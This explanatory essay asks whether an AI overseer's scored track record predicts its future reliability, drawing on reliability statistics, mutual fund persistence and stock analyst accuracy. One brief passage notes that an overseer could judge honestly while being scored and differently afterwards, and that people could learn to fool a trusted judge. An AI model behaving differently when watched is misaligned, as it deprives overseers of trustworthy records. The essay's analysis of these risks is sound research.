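# Does a Strong Track Record Predict the Future Reliability of AI Overseers?

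## How luck is separated from skill in an overseer's record

An AI overseer is a person or an AI system that judges whether another AI system's output or conduct is correct, safe or honest. Many overseers have a track record of past verdicts that someone has scored against answers that became known later. When several of these overseers disagree about a new case, the obvious choice is to believe the one that has been right most often. How well this works depends on how much of that overseer's record was luck and whether its skill carries over to the new case.

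Code review is one example. AI systems now write more code than people can check thoroughly. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's response, which is to have a model review the code. Suppose a company runs several such reviewers. Each has approved or flagged a hundred changes, and engineers have since found out which of those changes contained serious bugs. A reviewer that was right 90 times then approves a new change, while two that were right about 80 times flag it.

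Reviewers of this kind are LLM judges, large language models (LLMs) that grade or classify the output of other models. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) attribute their spread to the cost of human graders, who do the job well but are expensive and hard to find in sufficient numbers. LLM judges are part of scalable oversight, a wider field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the field. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at the relevant skills.

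The volume of evidence alone can be overwhelming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the evidence and then had to ask how far it could trust what the AI reported (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

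### Measures of accuracy

The problems overseers look for include mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of these are rare, so the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of an overseer's skill. If one code change in a hundred contains a serious bug, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of the bugs. The base rate is the frequency of the problem among the cases reviewed, here 1%.

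Two rates describe an overseer better than the share of correct verdicts does. Its hit rate is the share of bad cases that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. Balanced accuracy folds them into one number by averaging the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases passed:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

A reviewer that approves everything catches 0% of the bad cases and passes 100% of the good ones. The average of those two rates is 50%, the same score expected from flipping a coin.

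The choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two LLM judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 of the 917 acceptable responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B was right more often, 90% of the time to A's 85%, because most of the responses were acceptable and B wrongly flagged fewer of them. A judge that never flagged anything would have beaten both, at 92%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable responses passed, is higher for A, at 0.81 to B's 0.75.

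Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. The gap a judge measures between two models is the true gap times the difference between the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, which is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. If one model breaks the policy 10 points more often than another, A will measure a gap of about 6 points and B a gap of about 5. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, and choosing by plain accuracy found it 67.5% of the time. An overseer that guards against a single catastrophic act may need a different balance between misses and false alarms, since a miss would do far more harm.

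How likely a flag is to be right also depends on the base rate. About a third of A's flags were right, but if the base rate were 1%, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about one in twenty would be right.

### Skill, noise and the reliability ratio

An overseer's score on any measure is partly luck. If one overseer takes many tests of the same length, each with fresh cases, its scores will vary even though its ability does not. Its average score over all those tests is its true accuracy, and "skill" here means differences in true accuracy between overseers. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) uses the word in much the same way for forecasters, to mean consistently strong performance relative to others over enough questions to make luck less important.

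If luck has nothing to do with skill, the two add up in a simple way across a group of overseers. The quantity that adds is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which in turn measures how far scores typically lie from their average:

observed variance = skill variance + noise variance

The reliability ratio is the share of the differences between scores that reflects real differences in skill:

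reliability ratio = skill variance / observed variance

It runs from 0, where the ranking is pure luck, to 1, where luck plays no part. The best estimate of an overseer's true accuracy then follows:

best estimate = group mean + reliability ratio × (score − group mean)

In *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, Brennan (2012) credits the formula to a 1947 textbook by the statistician Truman Kelley. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every score toward the mean.

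Suppose the company's judges average 80% on 100 items each, and their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. For a judge whose true accuracy is 80%, luck in which items come up produces a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. Subtracting this noise variance of 16 from the observed variance of 25 leaves 9 for skill, so true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. The reliability ratio is 9/25 = 0.36. A judge that scored 90% is 10 points above average, and multiplying that lead by 0.36 gives 3.6 points, so the best estimate of its true accuracy is 83.6%. Brennan's expression for the remaining error, observed variance × ratio × (1 − ratio), gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points around that estimate.

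Luck accounts for much less of the variation in scores when records are longer. With 1,000 items per judge and the same spread of skill, noise variance falls from 16 to 1.6. The ratio of skill variance to total variance rises to 9/10.6, about 0.85, and the judge that scored 90% now has an estimated accuracy of 88.5%.

The judge that scored 90% on the first test will most likely score about 84% on a second test of 100 items, even though the judge has not changed. A judge that scored 70% will probably score about 76%. This is called regression to the mean. Extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because part of each score was luck. A company that did not expect this might conclude that its best judge had gotten worse, or that retraining its worst judge had worked.

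Shrinkage narrows the gaps between judges' scores, but it can change their ranking only when their records differ in length. A judge that scored 86% on 1,000 items has a best estimate of 85.1%, while the judge that scored 90% on 100 items has a best estimate of 83.6%. The company in the example should therefore prefer the judge that scored 86%.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) tested a close relative of Kelley's formula on baseball players. It used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The 18 averages varied barely more than chance alone would produce, so the method kept only 0.209 of each player's difference from the group average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 with the raw averages to 5.01 with the shrunken ones, which were closer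 for 15 of the 18 players.

One of the three exceptions was the leader, Roberto Clemente, who had hit .400. The method predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him as a hard case, because earlier seasons had already shown he was an exceptional hitter and the formula did not use those seasons. Shrinkage is accurate on average over a group but can be badly wrong about a member who really is unusual. The estimate for an overseer should therefore include any other evidence that the overseer is unusual.

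The evaluator also has to choose which group's mean to shrink a score toward. Brennan points out that one person has as many different estimates as groups they belong to. If the judge that scored 90% comes from a family of models that averages 86%, shrinking its score toward that average with the same ratio gives 87.4% instead of 83.6%. The ratio also depends on the group. It is smaller when the judges' true accuracies are closer together, so a lead in scores is the weakest evidence of skill on a shortlist of near-equals. Among judges whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same 100-item test has a ratio of 1/17, about 0.06, and a score of 90% shrinks to 80.6%.

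Published reliability figures for LLM judges can depend more on the answers being judged than on the judge's accuracy. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, check short science answers against ten-point checklists, then computed KR-20, a common coefficient of test consistency. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so the model's errors barely affected it. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed from one another moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones did measure its accuracy, showing that it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were there.

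In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges graded the same answers 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and the judges' own variation from one run to the next accounted for the other 44.7%. A single score can therefore be unreliable. These figures show how well one score separates good answers from bad, but not how a judge compares with other judges.

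Noise is easy to underestimate in practice. The figure of 4 points assumes 100 independent cases, and ten questions about one document provide less information than ten independent cases. Noise also increases when the events being measured are rare. At the base rate in Collot and colleagues' example, a record of 100 items would contain about eight violations, and a hit rate of 76% on those eight has a standard deviation of about 15 points. Balanced accuracy would then have noise of nearly 8 points, twice that of plain accuracy. (If the overseer missed none of the eight, this calculation would give the hit rate zero noise, which is plainly wrong.) However, when all judges grade the same items, a run of hard ones lowers all their scores together, so the gaps between judges are less noisy than the scores.

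Splitting the record avoids some of these difficulties. Brennan lists, as one definition of reliability, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test, so we can estimate reliability by scoring every overseer on two random halves of its cases and correlating the two sets of scores. In the example, halves of 50 items would correlate at about 0.22, which the standard correction for length raises to 0.36 for the full 100. Cases from the same document should go into the same half, because splitting them would inflate the correlation.

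### Choosing the best of many

People usually compare candidate overseers and choose the one with the best score, which is partly due to good luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's simplest case. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate, on average.

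Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of the effect when the candidates do differ. On average the winner's score exceeds its true value by

√(V × (1 − λ)) × m

where V is the variance of the error in a score, λ is the reliability ratio, and m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates: 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred. For the judges with 100 items each, the square root comes to √(16 × 0.64) = 3.2 points. The best of ten such judges therefore looks 4.9 points better than it is, and the best of a hundred looks 8 points better.

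Shrinkage with the right mean and ratio already corrects for this, so no second correction is needed. The best of ten overseers should score about 87.7%, and keeping 0.36 of its lead over the mean gives 82.8%, which is the same 4.9 points lower.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to collect at least 30 human labels per condition when correcting a judge's bias in a study. Thirty labels would be a very weak basis for ranking judges. The table extends the example to records of several lengths, keeping the mean true accuracy at 80% and the standard deviation at 3 points.

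| Items per judge | Standard deviation from chance alone | Reliability ratio | Best estimate for a judge that scored 90% | Average overstatement for the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 points | 0.14 | 81.4% | 10.4 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.36 | 83.6% | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 0.74 | 87.4% | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.85 | 88.5% | 0.8 points |

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck inflates the top scores on public leaderboards of AI models. These models do tasks rather than oversee anyone, but the arithmetic is the same. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, ranked the models on each, and recorded how far the winner's score on the small set exceeded its score on the full one.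 After rescaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. That is small in absolute terms, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller. Their method places 13 models in the leading tier.

The correction was also tested on tasks that weren't used to choose the top model. Each of 14 benchmarks was randomly split in half 200 times, and one half was used to rank the models and the other to rescore them. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Anyone choosing an overseer can run the same check if they have enough scored cases to hold back half. When candidates are closely matched, the overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

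At Anthropic, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, needed a judge for a tool that measures how often models show some unwanted behaviour. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores of 11 judge models with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1, without adjusting for its selection as the best of 11. Gupta and colleagues also caution that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' failures, though they labelled the 40 transcripts only after finishing that work and so did not tune the instructions to the test itself. Opus 4.1 may well be the best of the 11 judges for this tool with these instructions, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

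### What else a record has to assume

Using an overseer's record to predict its performance on new cases assumes that the score reflects skill, that the skill will last, that the new cases resemble the old ones, and that nobody is exploiting the record. Kelley's formula addresses only the first assumption, and it accounts only for luck.

Arbuzov separates an evaluator's noise, which is new at each judgment, from its bias, which recurs. Averaging over more cases reduces the noise but not the bias, so a score can be free of luck and still measure the wrong thing. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, concludes that repeating the judgment "sharpens a biased estimate". Nine of its twelve LLM judges were consistent enough to need only one reading of each essay, yet on three of four essay sets even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained human raters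 were from each other.

An overseer's record will not reveal a bias that the answer key shares. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made some edits to texts that left the quality being judged intact and others that changed it. Judges that scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts under the harmless edits scored only 0.319 for changing them when an edit called for it. They also found that simple models given only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. An LLM judge could build a respectable record on such labels by attending to length and layout.

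A reliability ratio from a single period doesn't measure whether skill will last into the next one. A supplier may update the model behind an LLM judge, and a human reviewer may tire or change jobs. Suppose only half of each judge's true lead survives into the following year. The judge that scored 90% on 100 items then keeps an estimated lead of 1.8 points instead of 3.6, and its estimate for that year drops to 81.8%. Measuring the fraction that survives requires scores from two separate periods, and the best-known studies of this kind are of mutual fund returns.

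The new cases may also differ from the old ones, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. Dev and colleagues tested four LLM judges on altered versions of items from four benchmarks and found that none was reliable throughout. On three of the benchmarks, they included tests that changed only the layout of the text, such as blank lines and indentation. On two of those three, the judges' average scores were lowest on the layout tests. The samples were small, at ten to sixteen items per benchmark, but a record compiled on tidy text would not have revealed the problem.

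Exploitation is a form of distribution shift in which someone chooses the cases. Zhu's judge made 25 of its 85 errors on five of 130 checklist lines. Its overall error rate of 4.72% is a fair forecast for answers that arrive at random, but much too low for answers from a writer who has learned which five lines those are. The overseer can also exploit the record itself, by judging honestly while someone is scoring it and differently afterwards. A longer record doesn't protect against either kind of exploitation. With 1,000 items an overseer keeps 85% of its lead, but people have more to gain by fooling it when its verdict counts for more.

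## Mutual fund managers and whether past performance lasts

A mutual fund pools the savings of many investors. The manager of an active fund picks stocks or bonds to try to beat the market, while a passive fund, or index fund, holds whatever is in a published index. Thousands of active managers have reported returns for decades, so researchers can compare each manager's results from one period to the next. They call it persistence when managers who did well in one period tend to do well in the next.

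### Alpha and persistence

A fund can earn a high return just by taking more risk. Alpha is the part of its return beyond what its risks would have earned. Suppose stocks beat Treasury bills by 8 percentage points in a year, and a fund's value swings 1.2 times as much as the market. An investor could get the same market exposure without a stock picker and earn 1.2 × 8 = 9.6 points more than bills. If the fund earned 11 points more than bills, its alpha is 1.4 points.

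Researchers estimate alpha by regression, usually from monthly returns:

fund return − bill rate = alpha + b × (market return − bill rate) + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + noise

Size is the return of small companies minus that of large ones. Value is the return of stocks that are cheap relative to the company's accounts minus that of expensive ones. Momentum is the return of stocks that have recently risen minus that of stocks that have recently fallen. A manager who only buys cheap stocks gets no credit when cheap stocks in general do well. The full equation is the four-factor model. The three-factor model drops momentum, and the one-factor model keeps only the market.

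Fama and French (2010) point out in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that active investors as a group must have zero alpha before costs, because one investor's gain is another's loss, and therefore negative alpha after costs. Their estimates of average alpha after fees for US stock funds between 1984 and 2006 range from −0.8% to −1.0% a year, a shortfall about equal to what the funds charged.

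In *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, Choi and Zhao (2020) repeated the best-known test of persistence, which Mark Carhart published in 1997. Each January they sorted US stock funds into ten groups by the previous year's return, then tracked each group's return for a year. Between 1963 and 1993, the top group went on to beat the bottom group by 0.75% a month. Between 1994 and 2018, the gap was 0.27% a month, which is too small to tell apart from chance.

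### The S&P scorecard

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500 index, publishes a simpler test every year. It ranks funds by return within categories such as large-cap (funds that hold big companies) and counts how many stay near the top. If luck alone decided the rankings, a fund in the top half one year would have a 50% chance of staying there the next year and a 0.5⁴ = 6.25% chance of staying there for all of the next four. The table compares results for the end of 2025, from *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, with the rates expected from chance.

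| Starting group | Test | Passed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 large-cap funds, top half in 2021 | Top half every year through 2025 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| 1,010 US stock funds of all kinds, top half in 2021 | Top half every year through 2025 | 7.9% | 6.25% |
| 164 large-cap funds, top quarter in 2021 | Top quarter every year through 2025 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 173 large-cap funds, top quarter in 2023 | Top quarter in 2024 and 2025 | 28.9% | 6.25% |
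| 113 small-cap funds, top quarter for 2015–2020 | Top quarter for 2020–2025 | 2.7% | 25% |
| 38 high-yield bond funds, top quarter for 2015–2020 | Top quarter for 2020–2025 | 47.4% | 25% |

Ganti and colleagues take the 4.5% as evidence that outperformance tends to come from luck, but it is weak evidence. It amounts to 15 funds, when about 21 would be expected by chance, and a shortfall of that size is well within ordinary random variation. The 0% is weaker still, since fewer than one of the 164 funds would be expected to pass by chance.

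The year-by-year counts are more informative. Of the 334 large-cap funds in the top half in 2021, 196 were still there in 2022, but only 23 of those stayed there in 2023, when chance would have kept about 98. The survivors then did much better than chance, with 17 of the 23 remaining through 2024 and 15 of those 17 through 2025. Independent coin flips would almost never produce one very bad year among three good ones, but funds that hold similar stocks would, because they rise and fall in the rankings together.

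This also explains how large-cap funds could fail the five-year test but pass the three-year one. The three-year test starts in 2023, just after the rankings turned over, and 29% of its top-quarter funds stayed on top, more than four times the chance rate. In the previous edition, the three-year test started a year earlier, and 0% stayed on top.

### Reversals and changed conditions

Small-cap funds, which invest in small companies, had the most extreme result. Of the 113 in the top quarter for the five years to December 2020, 66 (58%) were in the bottom quarter for the following five years, and three were still in the top quarter. None of the 113 funds in the bottom quarter for the first period stayed there, and 35 (31%) rose to the top quarter. Mid-cap funds followed a similar pattern.

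Luck cannot explain this. If the first ranking had been pure noise, regression to the mean would have spread the winners evenly across the four quarters of the second ranking. Most landed at the bottom instead, so whatever put them at the top in the first period probably hurt them in the second. The most likely explanation is investment style. A manager who favours one kind of small company looks brilliant while that kind is in demand and incompetent afterwards, even though the manager's approach hasn't changed.

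Choi and Zhao found that styles also explain part of why Carhart's result disappeared. Carhart had attributed most of the persistence he found to momentum, because last year's winning funds held stocks that had recently risen, and those stocks tended to keep rising. With all four factors in the regression, the gap between top and bottom groups in the earlier period shrinks from 0.75% a month to 0.24%. After 1993 the styles earned less, with the one-factor alpha of value falling from 0.58% to 0.21% a month and that of momentum from 0.84% to 0.62%. Last year's winners also relied on those styles somewhat less, and they did worse even after adjustment for style.

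A reversal driven by style also makes the sample smaller than it looks. Sixty-six small-cap funds fell from the top quarter to the bottom quarter, but if most had made the same bet, they are closer to one observation than to 66. The result also depends on the dates. When Ganti and colleagues compared the three years to December 2022 with the next three, 26% of the top small-cap funds stayed on top, about what chance would give. Large-cap funds reversed over the same periods, with 49% of the bottom quarter rising to the top.

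High-yield bond funds, which lend to companies with weak credit, were by contrast the most persistent of nine categories. Eighteen of the 38 in the top quarter stayed there, and only three fell to the bottom. If the 38 were independent, chance would rarely produce so many, though picking out the highest of nine categories exaggerates the persistence. The scorecard also ranks funds by return instead of alpha, so a fund that always takes more risk, or always charges less, can stay near the top without any skill at picking bonds. Only one of the 41 high-yield funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025, but a modest lasting advantage can show up in a five-year total and still be too small to keep a fund in the top quarter every year.

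### Disputes over the scorecard

K. J. Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue that SPIVA, S&P's main scorecard, makes active managers look worse than they are. SPIVA counts how many active funds fall short of an index. According to the Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026), they judged closed funds by their returns up to closure instead of counting them as failures, gave large funds more weight, and compared active funds with real index funds instead of with an index, which nobody can hold without paying fees. By this method, 43% of the money in US stock funds outperformed over the five years to 2024, against SPIVA's figure of 15%. For high-yield bonds the figures were 86% and 46%.

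In Financial Planning's *Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says*, S&P replies that it counts funds equally, whatever their size, because it is measuring managers. It adds that active managers promise to beat the market, not a basket of index funds. Both methods are defensible, because an investor wants to know how the average dollar did, while someone studying skill wants to know how the average manager did.

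Each side has money at stake. S&P licenses its indexes to passive funds, so it gains when investors give up on active ones. The Investment Adviser Association represents investment firms, and its Active Managers Council commissioned the 2026 study. The council had also supported an earlier review by the same professors, Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2019), *Challenging the Conventional Wisdom on Active Management*. The association's chief executive told Financial Planning that it had not pushed for particular findings. The same article cites the research firm Morningstar, which found that 21% of active funds had beaten passive ones over the past decade.

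The criticism is weaker against the persistence figures, because they compare funds with one another and do not depend on the choice of index. How closed funds are treated does affect them, since a fund that has closed cannot stay on top. But excluding every small-cap fund that closed, merged or changed style makes the reversal stronger, with 66 of the remaining 88 winners falling to the bottom quarter.

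### A bootstrap test for luck

A lack of persistence does not prove a lack of skill. Fama and French note that persistence tests usually rank funds on short records, which are mostly noise, so skilled managers may be scattered through every group. They instead used each fund's whole history to test whether alphas varied more across funds than luck could explain. Their method is a five-step bootstrap, which creates artificial histories by drawing repeatedly from real data.

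1. Estimate the alpha of each of 3,156 funds from its monthly returns between January 1984 and September 2006.
2. Subtract each fund's alpha from all its monthly returns. The returns keep their real ups and downs, but every fund now has a true alpha of exactly zero.
3. Draw 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and use the same months for every fund. Funds that moved together in reality then still do.
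4. Estimate every fund's alpha again from the drawn months, and divide it by its standard error to get a t-statistic, which keeps short or volatile records from dominating. Any alpha that turns up now is luck.
5. Repeat the draw 10,000 times, and compare the average spread of t-statistics with the real one.

| Position among funds | Luck only | Real funds, after fees | Real funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
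| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

An alpha of zero after fees means that a manager has just enough skill to cover costs. Fama and French compared real funds with simulations in which every manager had a true alpha of zero. Real funds did worse at almost every percentile, and only the top few percent matched the simulations. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they were in the sample, yet the 90th percentile was higher in about 90% of the simulations. Fama and French conclude that most managers with such records were lucky. Some good managers are probably among the top few percent, but their returns don't distinguish them from bad managers who were lucky.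 As a group, those top funds had an estimated alpha of about zero, no better than low-cost index funds.

Before fees, the actual spread of fund returns is wider at both ends than luck alone would produce, so some managers have skill and others hurt returns. To estimate how much skill varies, Fama and French ran the simulations again with known amounts of skill added. A standard deviation of 1.25% a year in true alpha fitted best. The typical standard error of a single fund's alpha was much larger, about 3.4% a year. These figures imply a reliability ratio of about 0.12, so if a fund's measured alpha is 5 points above average, the best estimate of its true alpha is only 0.6 points above average. The average fund had a record of 112 months, and at that level of noise it would need nearly 70 years of returns to reach a ratio of one half.

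### Two tests that err in opposite directions

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, had already used a bootstrap and concluded, more favourably, that a substantial share of managers, though not most, had enough skill to earn investors more than they charged. Their 2005 working paper covered 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. Luck alone should have given nine of these funds an alpha above 10% a year, but 29 had one. They also found that the top tenth of funds tended to keep their lead.

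Kosowski and colleagues' main test resampled each fund separately. Fama and French object that this ignores how funds move together. If many funds own the same stocks, the same good luck lifts them all, so a cluster of high alphas is less surprising than it would be among independent funds. In the original test, more than 99% of simulations had a 95th percentile below the real one, which looked like strong evidence of skill. When Fama and French drew the same months for every fund, the figure dropped to 82%. It dropped to 68% when they also included funds with as little as eight months of returns. Kosowski and colleagues had required 60 months, which favours funds that did well enough to survive.

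Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested methods for detecting skill among mutual funds. They built artificial sets of funds from real returns and gave a known share of the funds a known amount of skill. When no fund had any skill, the method of Kosowski and colleagues should have falsely detected it 5% of the time. It did so between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on the part of the ranking examined.

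Fama and French's method had the opposite fault of missing real skill. Harvey and Liu tested it by giving 5% of funds enough skill to earn, on average, three quarters of a percentage point of alpha for each point of volatility that the benchmark did not explain. The method detected this skill at most 15% of the time, even with a 10% false-alarm rate allowed. Funds with short histories caused the problem. A fund with 23 months of returns may get only 11 in a random draw, and so few months can produce a very large t-statistic by chance. These chance results widen the luck-only distribution so much that real skill no longer stands out from it. The same distortion probably makes the 1.25% estimate of the spread in skill somewhat low.

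Harvey and Liu recommend keeping Fama and French's shared months but either requiring 60 months of returns or discarding implausible t-statistics. With these corrections, their results fall between those of the two earlier studies. Even with the 60-month rule, the test detected the same amount of added skill at most 22% of the time in a five-year sample. In those simulations, the highest alpha among the unskilled funds was on average larger than the highest among the skilled ones, because there were so many more unskilled funds. An investor who picked the fund with the highest alpha would therefore usually have picked an unskilled fund that had been lucky.

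The results depend on the period studied as well as the method. Riley (2021), in *Can Mutual Fund Stars Still Pick Stocks?*, repeated the analysis of Kosowski and colleagues and got similar results for 1975 to 2002, but found no sign that managers had enough skill to more than cover their costs between 2003 and 2017. Riley is one of the three critics of SPIVA, but this finding goes against the case that the industry's council makes.

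### How skill can exist without persistent returns

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explain how managers could differ greatly in skill while their investors' returns show no persistence. In their model, each manager has a fixed ability to beat the market, but costs per dollar rise as the fund grows. Large trades move prices against the buyer, and good ideas run out. What investors expect to earn beyond the market is therefore

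expected excess return = estimated skill − cost per dollar at the fund's current size

Suppose investors think a manager's skill adds 2% a year, and the fund has grown until costs and fees also take 2%. After a very good year, investors raise their estimate to 3%. They add money until the larger fund's costs and fees take 3%, so the expected excess return is zero again. The manager is as skilled as before and earns more, since fees are a percentage of a bigger fund. Skill therefore affects the fund's size and the manager's pay, but doesn't lead to above-average returns the next year.

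Investors in the model learn from returns as Kelley's formula prescribes. They weight a new fund's first result by the reliability ratio, and as the record grows, each further year changes their estimate less. Berk and Green (2002) fitted an earlier version of the model to data on fund flows and survival, and found the data consistent with 80% of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees.

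Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions. The model implies that every fund should have an alpha of zero after costs, but most funds were clearly below that. It also implies that active investors as a group beat the market before costs, which is arithmetically impossible if passive investors earn the market return. Kosowski and colleagues found that the top tenth of funds lost their lead more slowly than the model suggests. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argued that the model wrongly accounts for changes in fund size that come from investment returns. These objections count against the claim that most managers are worth their fees. A weaker version of the model, in which inflows reduce some of a good manager's advantage, could still hold, and it would be enough to make returns a poor guide to skill.

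### From funds to overseers

Style may be the closest parallel between funds and AI overseers. LLM judges built on the same underlying model may share strengths and blind spots, so that a whole group scores well on one year's cases and badly on the next year's. Agreement among these judges would then be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges. Fund researchers separate style from alpha, and a company could similarly record each judge's accuracy for each type of case. A judge whose lead comes from easy cases about code formatting would then not get credit for finding security flaws.

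Unlike reviewers, fund managers compete with each other. A manager can beat the market only at another investor's expense, and success brings in money that makes further success harder. One reviewer's correct verdict does not make another reviewer wrong, and an LLM judge does not find fewer bugs in a piece of code because the company has sent it ten times as many others. Its skill can last as long as the judge and the cases stay the same. Skill is also much easier to measure in grading. With the spread of skill assumed for the company's code reviewers, about 180 independent scored cases give a reliability ratio of one half. A typical fund would need most of a century to reach the same ratio.

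Something like Berk and Green's mechanism can still apply to an overseer when people want to get bad work past it, since they gain most by fooling the overseer that a company relies on. That overseer's hit rate could then fall because the company trusts it, just as a fund's returns fall because investors trust its manager.

Stock analysts are a better comparison than fund managers for an overseer that nobody is trying to fool. Anyone can later check analysts' published forecasts against a company's reported earnings, and a forecast does not become less accurate because more people believe it.

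## Stock analysts, their accuracy and their reputation

Stock analysts at brokerage firms each follow a handful of companies, usually in one industry. They publish forecasts of a company's earnings per share (its profit divided by its number of shares) and advise investors to buy, hold or sell the stock. A forecast for a particular year can be checked against the earnings the company later reports, but the advice is hard to score because it has no end date.

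Forecasting earnings is much closer to grading than managing a fund is. Several analysts forecast the same company's earnings, the actual figure is known within months, and the task stays the same from year to year. Forecasts are also plentiful. In *Are all analysts equal?*, Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2004) studied US companies from 1984 to 2002, using an average of 28,781 forecasts a year from 2,532 analysts. But individual records are short. The median analyst stayed in the business for about four years and covered any one company for two.

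### Scoring a forecast

An error of ten cents may be excellent for a company with unpredictable profits and poor for one with steady profits. Researchers therefore rank each analyst against others who cover the same company in the same year. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, turn the ranks into scores between 0 and 100:

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

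In their example, eight analysts cover a company. The closest misses by 12 cents and scores 100. The next three all miss by 25 cents, so each gets the average of ranks two to four and scores 71.4. The last misses by 80 cents and scores 0. An analyst's record is the average of such scores over companies and years.

Ranking removes differences in difficulty, much as having every LLM judge grade the same items does, but it also ignores the size of the errors. The analysts who missed by 25 cents would have scored no better if they had missed by 13 cents.

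Timing also complicates comparisons between analysts, because one who waits until just before a company reports its earnings knows more than one who published a forecast months earlier. Six studies published between 1976 and 1991 found no analysts who were more accurate than others over several years. In *A Re-Examination of Financial Analysts' Differential Earnings Forecast Accuracy*, Sinha, Brown and Das (1997) attribute those findings to a failure to allow for the age of forecasts. When they compared each analyst with a randomly chosen one who had forecast the same company's earnings at about the same date, they found differences in accuracy.

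### How much of an accuracy lead lasts

Sinha and colleagues then checked whether the differences persisted in later years. Analysts who had been superior for one to four years generally stayed superior, but inferior analysts did not stay inferior. *Lured by the Consensus* (Michaely, Rubin and colleagues, 2017) used a larger sample, with 485,815 rankings between 1992 and 2015. It found that analysts above the median in one year tended to be above it the next, and that those above it for one company also tended to be above it for the others they covered.

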